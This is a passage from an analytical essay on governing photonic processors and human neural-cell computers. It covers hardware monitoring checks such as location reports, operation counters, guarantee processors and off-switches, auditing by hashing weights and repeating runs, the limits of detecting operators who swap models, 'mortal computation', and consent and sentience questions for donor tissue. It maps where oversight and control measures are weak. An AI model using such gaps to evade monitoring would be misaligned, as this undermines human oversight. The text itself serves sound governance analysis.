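Photonic processors are as easy to withhold as GPUs, since a seller can refuse an order and a cloud company can close an account. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark can also cut off remote users. Cells are harder to withhold because a stem cell line keeps dividing, and laboratories can make new lines from skin or blood.

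Overseers can count a photonic processor's operations as long as it runs ordinary neural networks, because the number of operations can be calculated from the network's size. They can also roughly count the neurons and spikes in a cell culture, but nobody knows how to turn either number into a measure of capability.

Photonic processors differ most from GPUs in their supply chain. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines these chips depend on. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data centre GPUs. Photonic processors have no equivalent dominant supplier, because their designs use such different parts. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a core with two lithium niobate modulators, a semiconductor laser and a light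 receiver. Other machines use silicon circuits, tiny LEDs or lenses. The channels that guide light on a chip are also hundreds of nanometres wide, so making them doesn't require the most advanced lithography.

The optical part of a photonic computer needs electronics to work. Lightmatter's package contains 50 billion transistors, and each of its servers has two Intel processors. Controls on advanced digital chips therefore still affect the fastest photonic machines, though they affect a design less if it can use older electronics.

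The market for neural computers is also concentrated, but only because it is tiny. Many more suppliers could enter if demand grew, because several universities have already built their own systems and an electrode 30 micrometres wide is very large by chip-making standards.

Sastry and colleagues discuss new hardware only in a footnote, where they call optical computing "mostly speculative" and note that brain-inspired chips probably still need the silicon supply chain. Their description of optical computing still holds for training large models. It is out of date for inference, since Dumé reported two working photonic chips a year later and Lumai now has a server that runs Llama 70B.

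They warn more broadly that better hardware and algorithms make any given AI capability cheaper each year, which slowly weakens controls on chips. This applies to better GPUs as much as to photonic processors. They recommend reviewing lists of controlled technologies at least once a year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also recommends that countries keep renegotiating their thresholds. It argues that developers with the most computing power will probably stay ahead, so controls can move with the frontier instead of keeping to a fixed limit. That seems right for photonic processors, provided the definitions of controlled hardware include them.

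### Checks that could sit in the surrounding electronics

Researchers have proposed building some of the monitoring into AI hardware. Ansari reviewed 20 such mechanisms in April 2026 and rated how close each is to use. The first two columns below give a selection, and the other columns show whether each check would carry over to unconventional hardware.

| Check | Readiness | On a photonic processor | On a neural culture |
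|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Deployable now | Works unchanged | Works for rented cultures |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now, for coarse detection | Works, with new reference figures | Power draw is too small |
| Recognizing training runs from usage patterns | Deployable now, if operators cooperate | Needs new examples to learn from | No known pattern to look for |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Works | Works |
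| Location reports | Near-term | Could use a secure chip in the package or server | Could use a secure chip in the unit's computer |
| Operation counter | Needs research and development | Could count matrix steps in the control chip | Could count only pulses and recorded spikes |
| Separate guarantee processor | Needs research and development | Could sit between memory and converters | Could sit between computer and electrodes |
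| Hardware off-switch | Needs research and development | Could sit in the control chip | Could block stimulation and output |

Most of these checks don't involve the part of a machine that does the arithmetic. For a location report, for example, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. Several such servers can narrow down the position. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen would cost less than $1 million over several years. The secure chip that answers could sit beside a photonic core as easily as beside a GPU.

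An operation counter might be simpler on a photonic processor. Lightmatter's cores do the same number of operations at every step, so the control electronics would only have to count steps. But the total would include runs repeated to average out noise, so the inspector would also have to know how often the machine repeats them. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

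A more ambitious proposal is a guarantee processor, a second chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. It could record which weights the machine loaded and how much work it did, and block work that breaks agreed rules. A photonic processor already has a suitable place for one, because every number has to pass through digital electronics on its way to the converters. The enclosure may be more of a problem, because a large volume would be harder to protect than a single chip. Lightmatter's six chips share one package, but Meyer and colleagues filled a rack unit with separate components, and a server built around lenses also needs room for the light.

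The guarantee processor couldn't confirm that the optics had multiplied correctly. It would have access to the digital inputs and outputs of the optics, but would need a way to determine whether a discrepancy was noise.

The off-switch design that Ansari describes in most detail spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block needs up to 40,000 transistors and stops the circuits around it if the owner's licence runs out. Together, the blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.8% of the number in Lightmatter's processor. Disabling the circuits that stabilize that processor's optical components might also work as an off-switch, since its answers would presumably become unreliable without them.

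None of this is ready even for GPUs. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such features and another 4 years before enough chips have them. Photonic companies have an advantage because they have sold so few machines that hardly any would need replacing. But young companies have little reason to pay for a feature that no customer or law requires.

Small production runs also change how inspectors should sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If a share *p* of devices is examined and *n* have been tampered with, the chance of catching at least one is:

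$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1,000 devices have been altered, the chance of finding at least one is 63%. If only 10 have been altered, which could be a meaningful share of one year's photonic servers, the chance is 1%. Raising that 1% to 90% would require examining about one device in five.

### What an auditor can do

An auditor who has found the machine and gained access still has to examine the AI system on it, which mostly involves five tasks.

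| Task | GPU | Photonic processor | Neural culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the weights | Yes | Yes, but the optics apply them imperfectly | No; only the surrounding software |
| Repeat a run | Exactly, with the right records | Approximately | No |
| Copy the system for testing | Yes | Yes, with a check on the real hardware | No |
| Restore an earlier state | Yes | Yes, after recalibration | No |
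| Stop it | Yes, though copies may remain | Yes, though copies may remain | Yes, but killing the cells is irreversible |

### Inspecting the weights

The weights on most photonic processors start as an ordinary digital file. An auditor can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of an approved version. The auditor can also load the file onto a GPU and use any existing tool for looking inside neural networks.

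But the file doesn't fully describe what the machine computes, because the optics never apply the weights exactly. The auditor also needs the calibration records, any correction software and a measurement of the noise.

Chips are harder to inspect when they are trained on the device, as the lithium niobate core and other groups' optical networks have been. Someone can still save the settings as numbers, but these may compensate for flaws in one particular chip, so running them on a GPU could give misleading results. Some research chips also have part of the calculation etched into them, so an auditor would have to check the design files and perhaps the chip itself.

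A neural culture has no weight file. If each of the 200,000 neurons in a CL1 had only 100 synapses, the culture would have 20 million connection strengths, and no instrument can read them all from living tissue. Kashif and colleagues similarly describe brain-inspired chips that keep learning as "harder to freeze, replicate, or inspect".

An auditor can still learn a lot from the software, because the encoder, the decoder and the feedback rule are all ordinary files. In reservoir computing, the readout contains everything the researchers deliberately trained. In the Doom demonstration, the software may have done all the learning, so inspecting it could explain most of what the system does.

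### Repeating a run

An auditor can check what a company has done with its hardware by picking a recorded run, repeating it and comparing the results. If the company claims that it ran an approved model but ran another one, the results should differ.

Repeating a computation exactly can be hard even on GPUs, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on the software, the type of chip and how many requests they process together. *Hawkeye* (2026) therefore warns that even an honest computation may not match an auditor's repeat.

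*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that these differences are mostly predictable. Repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards, when they used the same type of GPU, weights, software, division of work among GPUs and number of requests processed together. The exceptions came from a few routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the calculations a small language model performs on four types of NVIDIA GPU, so the auditor doesn't need the same hardware.

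When results must match exactly, a dishonest operator can't explain away a discrepancy, and spot checks become more powerful. The sampling formula above also applies here, with *p* as the share of false records and *n* as the number of records checked. If a company misreports 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. By Cankaya's estimates, a few dozen server processors could repeat that many typical requests in a day.

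Where auditors can't control all the conditions, they have to allow for some mismatch. *DiFR* (2025) points out that real services often use several types of GPU and their own software. Hardware faults are a minor problem by comparison. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites two studies that found between 1 and 30 random memory errors per billion hours of device operation. An unexplained mismatch on a GPU is therefore worth investigating.

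Mismatches are normal on a photonic processor. The Heidelberg rack was still off by about 3% after a lot of averaging. So an auditor can't demand an exact match and has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

Averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose the random error in one output has a typical size of 1, and switching to an unapproved model shifts that output by 0.1. A single comparison can't reveal the switch. If the auditor averages 900 comparisons, the random error shrinks by a factor of 30, to 0.033, about a third of the shift. But if a badly calibrated component shifts the output by 0.2, the auditor can't tell whether a change of 0.1 comes from the model or the machine, unless they have a recent and trustworthy calibration to subtract.

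When a language model runs on noisy hardware, the noise can occasionally change a token, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. The auditor can avoid this by feeding in the recorded text one token at a time and comparing the scores the machine gives to possible next tokens. Cankaya used the same technique on GPUs.

It would also help to separate the exact steps from the noisy ones. If the machine saves the numbers that come out of its converters, the auditor can repeat the later digital steps exactly and needs a tolerance only for the optical multiplication. Saving every number is impractical, since Lightmatter's processor produces 512 outputs per step at 500 million steps per second, or 256 gigabytes per second at one byte per output. A random sample would be enough for spot checks if it were chosen by a component that the operator can't influence.

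*RACE-AIMC* (2026) describes a related method for analogue electronic chips that multiply with electric currents. It uses one set of data to measure several chips, another to choose a chip and a minimum confidence for accepting its answers, and a third to calculate a statistical limit on the errors among accepted answers. Photonic chip companies could offer their customers a similar guarantee. It would cover errors from ordinary noise on the tested chip, but it wouldn't show whether an operator had swapped the model, and it would become unreliable if the chip drifted.

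An auditor can't verify a run on a neural culture by repeating it, because the first run may have changed the cells, and their responses also shift from day to day. If a second run gives a different answer, the auditor can't tell whether the operator lied, the culture learned from the first run, or the cells' responses drifted.

An auditor can still check the software half. If the operator records every pulse and every spike, the auditor can feed the recorded spikes through the decoder and should get exactly the same actions. This would show whether the operator used the declared decoder, but not whether the cells would do the same again.

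### Copying, restoring and stopping

Copies make it much easier to test an AI system thoroughly. An evaluator can start 3,000 identical copies of a digital model, try something different on each and throw them away, so no test affects another. A model that runs on a photonic processor can be tested the same way, and most of the tests can run on GPUs. The evaluator should repeat a sample of them on the optical machine in case noise changes the answers, particularly where a small change could alter the model's decision, such as whether to refuse a dangerous request.

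A culture cannot be copied, and each test may change it. The nearest alternative is to grow many cultures from the same cells, train them in the same way and report how much their behaviour varies. This takes months and gives weak guarantees. If none of *n* independent tests fails, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That limit is 10% for 30 cultures, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 runs of a digital model.

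Digital systems are also easy to restore, because a developer can reload an earlier file if an update makes a model worse. A photonic processor may need recalibration first. Biologists can freeze young neurons before putting them on the chip, but thawed neurons have to grow new connections, so freezing can't bring back an earlier version of a trained culture. Developers can restore the encoder settings and readout, and the readout-transfer experiments suggest that these may be useful with new cells after some adjustment.

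A photonic processor is easy to stop by turning off its laser or power. The bigger problem, which also arises with GPUs, is that switching off one machine doesn't delete the model file or stop copies that may be running elsewhere.

An operator can stop a culture in two ways. Switching off the stimulation and ignoring the output ends the system's effect on the world at once, but the cells stay alive and keep firing. Letting the cells die permanently removes whatever they had learned. After an accident, disconnecting the culture is the better first step, because an auditor can't learn what went wrong from dead cells. The auditor should examine the disconnected culture quickly, though, since it will keep changing. Whether there are also moral limits on killing a culture is a separate question.

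### Mortal computation

The differences between a culture and a digital model arise because what a culture learns is useful only on its own hardware. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton described this kind of computation in 2022 and called it mortal because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). Some physical systems can learn by exploiting the peculiarities of their own hardware, such as unknown variations in its wiring, so what they learn doesn't work on any other piece of hardware. An ordinary program is immortal in this sense because it runs equally well on another computer.

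*Mortal Computation* (2023) develops the idea further and argues that artificial general intelligence may need this kind of computing. This is a hypothesis, and the abilities of today's language models, which are all immortal, count against it.

Kleiner notes that Hinton's idea of mortal computation can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that no outsider fully knows, so better instruments could in principle let someone measure a culture in enough detail to copy it. On the second, the computation depends on physical properties that go beyond what a standard digital computer does, so even a complete wiring diagram might not be enough to make a copy. Auditors can't copy a culture today on either reading.

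Mortality has safety benefits. A thief who breaks into a company's network can take the weights of a digital model and run them anywhere. To steal a culture, the thief has to carry off the box that houses it, keep it warm and feed the cells regularly, and the culture will still die within months. A culture also can't spread over the internet or run as a million copies, so whoever controls the box controls the only copy. Sastry and colleagues rate trained AI models low on detectability, and the ease of copying them is a large part of the problem.

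The protection is incomplete because someone could record how a culture responds to many inputs and train a digital network to imitate it. The imitation might be poor, but it would be as easy to copy as any other file.

Mortality also has a drawback, because researchers can't repeatedly test a system from the same starting point if they can't copy it. If a culture behaved dangerously once, they couldn't rewind it and try again with one detail changed, which is how engineers usually find the cause of a fault. Nor could a developer fix one culture and send the correction to the others.

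Mortality has only small benefits and drawbacks for current cultures, which play simple games. For a very capable culture, whether it helped on balance would depend on the threat. It would help most against theft and uncontrolled spread, but it would make it harder to check in advance whether the system was safe.

Most photonic processors run models whose weights can be copied to other hardware. The exception is a network trained on its own optical hardware, which may work less well on another chip. A regulator who wants photonic systems to be auditable could therefore ask developers to keep a version of the weights that runs acceptably on a digital machine.

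### Rager and Webster's case for safety research

Rager and Webster argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI safety researchers should study brain-like hardware before it becomes powerful. Their example is a network of tiny metal wires. A researcher puts a drop of liquid containing the wires on an insulating surface, where they settle into a random tangle. Electrical signals change the junctions between the wires, which gives the network a short-term memory. Like a cell culture, the network assembles itself and no two are alike, but it contains no living cells.

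Their argument starts with economics. GPUs use a lot of energy and are hard to make, while brain-like hardware could be faster, cheaper and more efficient, so they expect companies to invest in it. They then give three reasons for concern:

- **Interpretability.** Using an unknown tangle of wires as part of an AI system makes it harder to explain the system's decisions.
- **Long-term learning.** If researchers gave these networks lasting memory and learned to control how they rewire themselves, the networks might improve themselves in ways that nobody intended.
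- **Cheap manufacture.** A network made from a drop of liquid needs no advanced chip factory. If hobbyists could eventually make useful ones, governments would find it harder to monitor AI development.

They also argue that hardly anyone is working on this. A 97-page review of the field, published in 2022, contains only one paragraph on misaligned AI. They recommend paying people who already build such hardware to work on its safety, because these people understand how it behaves.

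Rager and Webster acknowledge that existing wire networks have mostly short-term memory, and they know of no training method that works only by changing the wires. They expect a digital computer to do the training and the wire network to run inference afterwards.

That expectation weakens the concern about interpretability. If a digital computer finds the trained settings, auditors can record them, and the wires serve much the same role as the tissue in reservoir computing. The tangle of wires would still be hard to explain, but the learning would take place outside it.

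Cheap wires also don't make the whole AI system cheap, because it still needs electrodes, converters, a readout, training data and enough devices to do something useful. Rager and Webster cite only basic tasks for these networks, such as recognizing images and speech. They also expected AI to move from large computing clusters to small distributed devices, which would favour efficient new hardware. Small devices now run more AI, but data centre electricity use is still expected to roughly double between 2025 and 2030.

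Another difficulty is that a grant to a hardware laboratory can speed up the hardware's development. Learning to control how the wires rewire themselves would make a network easier to understand, but it would also remove what Rager and Webster call the main obstacle to using these networks for AI. A funder could reduce this risk by paying for work with little commercial value, such as methods for recording a network's state or detecting that it has changed.

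The strongest version of their case is that safety methods take years to develop, so a small, inexpensive programme should start now. For neural cultures, it could fund controls that earlier experiments lacked, such as frozen decoders and cultures that receive another culture's feedback. These would show whether the tissue is learning at all, which safety researchers need to know before they study anything more exotic. The argument about cheap manufacture applies poorly to tissue, since a culture needs a cell laboratory and months of care.

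### What matters sooner

Optical inference is likely to matter for AI safety well before neural tissue does. It runs existing models, including large language models with known risks, and a customer could use it without retraining them. By contrast, the best-documented neural culture chose among three actions on a small grid.

Inference also makes up a large share of machine learning work. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of 80–90% from NVIDIA and 90% from Amazon's cloud business. If inference became ten times cheaper, a budget that now pays for 1,000 copies of an AI agent would pay for 10,000. Harms that depend on running many copies, such as automated fraud or spam, would become cheaper, as would useful work. The overall saving would be smaller if the optics sped up only the reading of prompts.

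But this continues a familiar trend, and GPUs might reach a tenfold saving in about seven years anyway if they keep improving at their current rate. Developers' safeguards, such as misuse filters and tests for dangerous abilities, also apply to models on optical servers. The new hardware adds only a few tasks: testing models on the machine that will run them, keeping calibration records, agreeing on how much repeated runs may differ, and including optical machines in hardware registries.

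Neural tissue could be a bigger change in principle, because it might lead to a new kind of mind. Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation, and some conscious animals can't run computer programs, then consciousness must be a mortal computation. This makes tissue seem especially important and gives some reason to doubt that today's AI is conscious. But much of the argument follows from Kleiner's definitions. A computation counts as immortal only if every system that performs it can also perform the basic instructions it is built from, so a brain that can't follow such instructions can't perform an immortal computation. Kleiner also accepts that a digital machine might be able to perform a mortal computation. And even if consciousness is a mortal computation, that doesn't show that a dish of 200,000 neurons is conscious.

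Tissue is very far behind conventional hardware as a source of dangerous capability. Even the 1,000 units planned for Singapore would hold their neurons in separate dishes, not in one network. There is no sign yet that joining cultures would produce anything like the abilities of a language model.

Regulators and funders should spend most of their effort on ordinary AI, a little on optical hardware and less on tissue, where good record-keeping is enough for now. Two results would justify spending more on tissue. One is a culture that keeps a skill for days without practice; DARPA's programme will test retention over 24 hours. The other is a culture that applies what it has learned to a task it has never practised. Both results would have to hold up with the encoder and decoder frozen, since otherwise the software might account for them.

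## Overseeing the use of human neural tissue

Neural cultures are grown from human cells and made of the kind of tissue that lets people feel pain, so they raise questions that photonic chips don't. A body reviewing a neural computing project would have to ask whether the donors agreed to this use of their cells and whether the tissue could have experiences. It would also have to check whether it has authority over the project, and it may well have none.

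### What the donors agreed to

Many researchers use existing stem cell lines, whose donors gave broad consent to future research. According to Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, those donors may not know that their cells could end up in organoid research. Most are even less likely to have foreseen their cells being used for computing. Henry Greely, a Stanford bioethicist, argues that controversial areas need more than blanket consent.

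Scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met at Asilomar in California in November 2025 to discuss oversight of research on human neural tissue. The meeting's report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), gives reasons why donors might object to using their tissue for computing in particular. Some people have religious or moral objections to "artificial life" or to hybrids of humans and machines, and others want brain tissue treated with dignity. The participants didn't agree on how specific donors' consent should be.

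Surveys suggest that many donors would want a say in how their cells are used. *Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes*, by Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues, reviewed 13 studies of what people think about brain organoids. In a Japanese survey of 326 people, 36% rejected broad consent once they knew that their cells might become brain organoids, and another 37% said it would depend on the circumstances, so at most 27% accepted it outright. In American interviews with 67 donors and parents of donors, most accepted broad consent for health research, but people who would give cells to help cure a disease might not want a company to rent those cells out as processors.

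The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, a May 2026 report from an independent British ethics body, recommends that consent forms mention organoids wherever researchers can realistically foresee such use. For computing, an adequate form would have to tell donors at least the following:

- Scientists may turn the cells into living brain cells and connect them to a computer that gives them tasks.
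- A company may sell the cells or rent them out, and it may not know what its customers use them for.
- The cell line can last indefinitely and carries the donor's genes, so it can never be completely anonymous.
- A donor who withdraws later may not be able to recall cell lines that already exist.
- The tissue contains none of the donor's memories or personality. Scientists consider this obvious, but some donors worry about it.

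The form should also let donors allow medical research but refuse computing uses, which ethicists call tiered consent. Another option, dynamic consent, keeps donors informed and lets them change their choices as new uses appear, but it costs more and some donors don't want further contact. Under a third, consent for governance, donors approve the rules and the oversight body instead of each study. Inarimori and colleagues suggest adding short, plain updates at important points, though this wouldn't satisfy donors who want to hear about each study before it starts.

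None of this helps with old cell lines, because tracing their donors is difficult and expensive. But computing companies can replace those lines more easily than medical researchers can. A laboratory studying a rare disease may need cells from one particular patient, whereas a culture that plays Pong doesn't need any particular person's genes. A company could therefore start again with new donors who explicitly agree to the use of their cells for computing. This would take time and require fresh tests of the cells, but the donors' consent would cover every culture grown from the new line.

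### Whether the tissue could feel anything

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics uses "sentience" to mean the capacity to have feelings such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy. Sentience matters because a sentient being has interests of its own. If a culture could suffer, it would have what philosophers call moral status, meaning that its owner would have to justify what it went through, as researchers do with laboratory animals.

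The Council found broad scientific agreement that present neural organoids lack the biological complexity associated with sentience. The Asilomar Conference participants reached a similar view, noting that organoids lack connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Many scientists think consciousness in mammals requires these connections. Organoids also have no sense organs, muscles to control or body to regulate unless someone transplants them into an animal.

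However, scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so both groups propose watching for warning signs. The table compares some of these signs with existing tissue.

| Proposed warning sign | What exists today |
|---|---|
| As many neurons as an animal that may be sentient | The largest organoids have one to two million, about as many as a honeybee; a CL1 has about 200,000 |
| Several brain regions working together | Researchers have joined four kinds of organoid, including thalamus and cortex, to study how touch and pain signals travel |
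| Sustained rhythmic activity | At least one study reported it in organoids, but flies have it too |
| Interaction with an outside world | Neural computers have a simple version, through the encoder and decoder |
| Signs that the tissue represents its own internal state | No agreed test |
| An experiment designed to reproduce pain responses | Neural computing has no need for this |

No single sign proves much. An organoid with as many neurons as a honeybee still lacks the bee's eyes, wings and long evolutionary history. But the fourth row raises a problem for neural computing, because having no senses and no way to act is one of the main reasons for thinking that organoids aren't sentient, and a closed loop is an attempt to supply both. The substitutes are still very crude, with only three signals and three actions in the grid world.

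The Council wants researchers to have a framework for spotting "sentience candidates", the philosopher Jonathan Birch's term for systems that might realistically be sentient. Finding warning signs would lead to closer ethical review, not an automatic ban. Britain used a similar approach for animals in a 2021 review, which assessed octopuses, crabs and their relatives against eight criteria, some about the nervous system and others about behaviour. The review influenced the decision to give these animals legal protection.

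On present evidence, letting a culture die doesn't harm it, although the donor may care what happens to the cells. If a culture became a sentience candidate, reviewers would have to consider its months of stimulation as well as its death. For example, they would need to know whether it feels the random pulses that follow a mistake.

### Why a game score is weak evidence

With animals, scientists can look for behaviour that makes sense only if the animal feels something. Behavioural tests like this are hard to apply to a neural culture, because its "behaviour" exists only in the software around it. The NESS (2022), a skeptics' website, calls Pong essentially a metaphor for what happened in the 2022 experiment. The software could have displayed the same pulses and spikes as hundreds of other things. If the programmers had drawn an animal fleeing a predator instead of a paddle, the cells would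 have done the same thing, but viewers might have thought the cells were frightened.

Learning from feedback doesn't require feelings either. The DQN program in the grid-world study also changed its choices to earn more reward, and nobody supposes it enjoyed this. The word "reward" describes what a signal does in training. The dopamine in FinalSpark's experiment isn't evidence of pleasure either, since a chemical can change how neurons fire without causing pleasure.

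A poor score is equally uninformative about consciousness. A completely paralysed person can't play Pong but is still conscious. A culture that failed every task could in principle have experiences that no decoder detects. Reviewers should therefore look mainly at what the tissue contains and how its parts connect.

### The dispute over "sentience" in a dish

The 2022 Pong paper used the disputed word "sentience" in its title, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. The team meant it in the technical sense of responding to sensory input through adaptive internal processes, and didn't claim that the cells felt anything. The journal's more modest summary was that the neurons adjusted their firing in a way that suggests an ability to learn goal-oriented tasks.

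Many neuroscientists objected. One expert told the Science Media Centre (2022), which collects scientists' comments for journalists, that the result was interesting but showed "simple" circuit responses, not science-fiction intelligence. In March 2023, the same journal published *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter from 30 researchers. It described a wave of positive media coverage and set out to explain a "widespread negative reaction" among scientists. The Nuffield Council cites the letter for the view that such terms lack scientific support and could mislead the public.

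The DishBrain team replied that it agreed that accurate communication is important. It said it had taken care not to oversell the work and had made no claims about treatments or cures. It also argued that the field needs standard definitions and invited other scientists to help write them.

The critics have the better case on the title. It can be correct under a technical definition, but most readers take "sentience" to mean feeling, as the Nuffield Council does, and the experiment didn't test for feeling. The technical definition is also so broad that a program that adapts to its sensor readings might qualify. "Neurons adapt to feedback" would have described the finding just as well. The team is right, though, that the field needs agreed terms. PsyPost's *How scientists are growing computers from human brain cells* similarly criticizes the term "organoid intelligence", which could suggest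 that organoids are comparable to AI systems.

### Committees without a remit

American universities have one kind of committee to protect research participants and another to protect laboratory animals. *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* (The Scientist, 2025) quotes Greely's point that organoids are neither people nor animals, so no committee looks at "the organoids as organoids". The committees that protect participants may check how researchers obtained the donor's consent, but not what the tissue later becomes. Some universities also have stem cell committees, which review one project at a time and can't follow the whole field.

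The law has similar gaps elsewhere. The Nuffield Council compared four countries:

| Country | Rules for the donated cells | Rules for the finished neural tissue |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Laws cover donated tissue and embryos, but stop applying once a cell line exists | No law or regulator |
| United States | Consent rules, plus limits on which embryonic cell lines can receive federal money | Largely unregulated at federal level if it comes from reprogrammed adult cells |
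| Germany | Strict limits on embryonic cell lines, which don't apply to reprogrammed adult cells | The national academy of sciences considers current regulation adequate, but wants monitoring |
| China | Guidelines call for dynamic consent | Guidelines call for specialist committees and several methods of watching for consciousness, but set no numerical limits |

China's April 2025 guidelines are the first to deal specifically with organoids, as far as the Council knows. The comparison leaves out Australia, Singapore and Switzerland, where the two main neural computing companies keep their machines.

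The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) provides the main international guidance. In its guidelines, the society finds no current evidence that organoids are conscious or perceive pain, but tells researchers to watch for ethical issues as the tissue matures or when they join several organoids together. According to the Asilomar report, researchers must report work on organoids in a dish, but review isn't mandatory, however complex the organoids are. The society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and some Asilomar participants doubted that sentience falls within its expertise.

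The Nuffield Council thinks new legislation would be premature. It recommends that tissue banks, regulators, funders and journal editors write best-practice guidance together, including a list of features that warrant closer scrutiny. It also wants every British research institution, including commercial ones, to log its neural organoid projects. A national register would be more useful, but no organization is an obvious choice to run one and nobody could force researchers to submit data, so the Council asks only that the relevant bodies meet to discuss it.

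According to the British Neuroscience Association (BNA, 2026), participants at a July 2026 meeting agreed to set up an alliance, coordinated by the Nuffield Council, to write the guidance. The Council's report is about organoids, but the CL1, the best-known neural computer on the market, holds a flat culture. Guidance limited to organoids could miss it, even though it raises the same consent questions. The guidance would be better if it covered any living human neurons used to process information, whatever shape they are grown in.

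### Customers who never touch the cells

Remote access widens these gaps. Suppose a researcher in London rents an organoid in Switzerland. The university's human-research and animal committees have no participant or animal to protect, and no human tissue arrives on campus, only a file of spike times. According to the Nuffield Council, FinalSpark doesn't require its users to disclose what they plan to do.

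Some of the Council's proposals would help. Its proposed log would cover projects that use organoids as well as those that create them, so it should include the London project. The Council also wants British tissue banks to refuse overseas requests if the stated purpose would break British law or ethical standards. This would work poorly for remote access, because a company that doesn't ask its customers about their plans can state its own purpose truthfully without telling the bank what they will do with the cells.

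The company that houses the cells is best placed to check how they are used. It knows which cell line it used, it can refuse customers, and all stimulation passes through its equipment. It could ask each user for a short description of the project, compare that with the donor's consent, and send unusual requests to an outside ethicist. Tissue banks could make these steps a condition of supplying cells. The burden would be small while there are only a few platforms and most users are researchers.

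A customer who buys a CL1 and grows the cells is harder to supervise. A university would still have its own committees, but the Nuffield Council warns that research in private companies may have no established ethics review. Journals can require proof of review before they publish, as some Asilomar participants suggested, but this wouldn't affect a company that doesn't want to publish.

### The fear of a backlash

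Most organoid researchers study how the brain develops and what goes wrong in disease. A STAT news story about the Asilomar meeting, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, called the arrival of computing a "rather unwelcome development" for the scientists who founded the field. Some fear that exaggerated claims will alarm the public and lead to broad restrictions on all organoid work. The fear is reasonable, because a law against "conscious computers" could easily cover the same tissue in a laboratory that studies autism or Alzheimer's disease. Patient advocates at Asilomar said they wanted oversight strong enough to keep the public's trust, but didn't want research to slow down.

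The Asilomar report blames the hype on journalists, but also on researchers looking for funding and university press offices looking for coverage. The Nuffield Council cites a 2022 analysis that found most news articles on neural organoids were neutral in tone, while the rest were either alarmed or too hopeful about cures.

The companies answer that they take the ethics seriously. Spichak reports that Cortical Labs and FinalSpark both work with bioethicists. Kagan, of Cortical Labs, also co-wrote a consensus paper with recommendations for regulators (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026, in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*). This is better than ignoring the critics, but an adviser the company chooses can't replace an independent reviewer. Some of the companies' forecasts are also still very bold. FinalSpark's Fred Jordan told Spichak that in ten years biocomputers will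 be "way more useful" than today's quantum computers. Publishing results with the controls that earlier experiments lacked would reassure other scientists more than another ethics statement would.

### How much precaution

Almost nobody in this debate thinks today's cultures are sentient. Participants disagree about what to do before anyone knows whether later cultures could be.

Hartung, of Johns Hopkins, told Spichak that the experiments are still very far from anything relevant to ethicists, although an ethicist attends all the laboratory's meetings. Inarimori and colleagues want attention to consciousness to be proportionate to the evidence. They point out that people in the Japanese survey worried more about unforeseen risks, commercialization and reproductive cloning. The surveyed scientists tended to doubt that organoids would ever become conscious, or that consciousness would change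 their moral status.

Others want to act earlier. Many at Asilomar argued for setting up monitoring now, while the risk is theoretical, to avoid improvising later. The Nuffield Council also cites two stronger proposals, one to bring organoids under the laws that protect research animals and another to regulate them by "gestational age", meaning the stage of fetal development they resemble.

Both stronger proposals fit neural computers poorly. Animal-research rules rely heavily on watching for pain and distress, and nobody knows what distress would look like in a dish. Gestational age is hard to apply because time in a dish isn't the same as maturity. Some organoids live for years, yet most of those in use resemble a fetal brain a few months after conception. A flat layer of neurons doesn't correspond to any stage of fetal development.

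The milder measures are easier to justify. Logging a project takes little time, and asking donors about the use of their cells in computing is right even if no culture ever feels anything. Those two steps are enough for now for flat cultures that play simple games. A full ethical review should be mandatory when a project combines several warning signs, for example by joining a thalamus, a cortex and a pain pathway, keeping the tissue alive for years and training it in a closed loop. Researchers can already do most of these things separately, so the guidance should cover the combination before anyone builds it.
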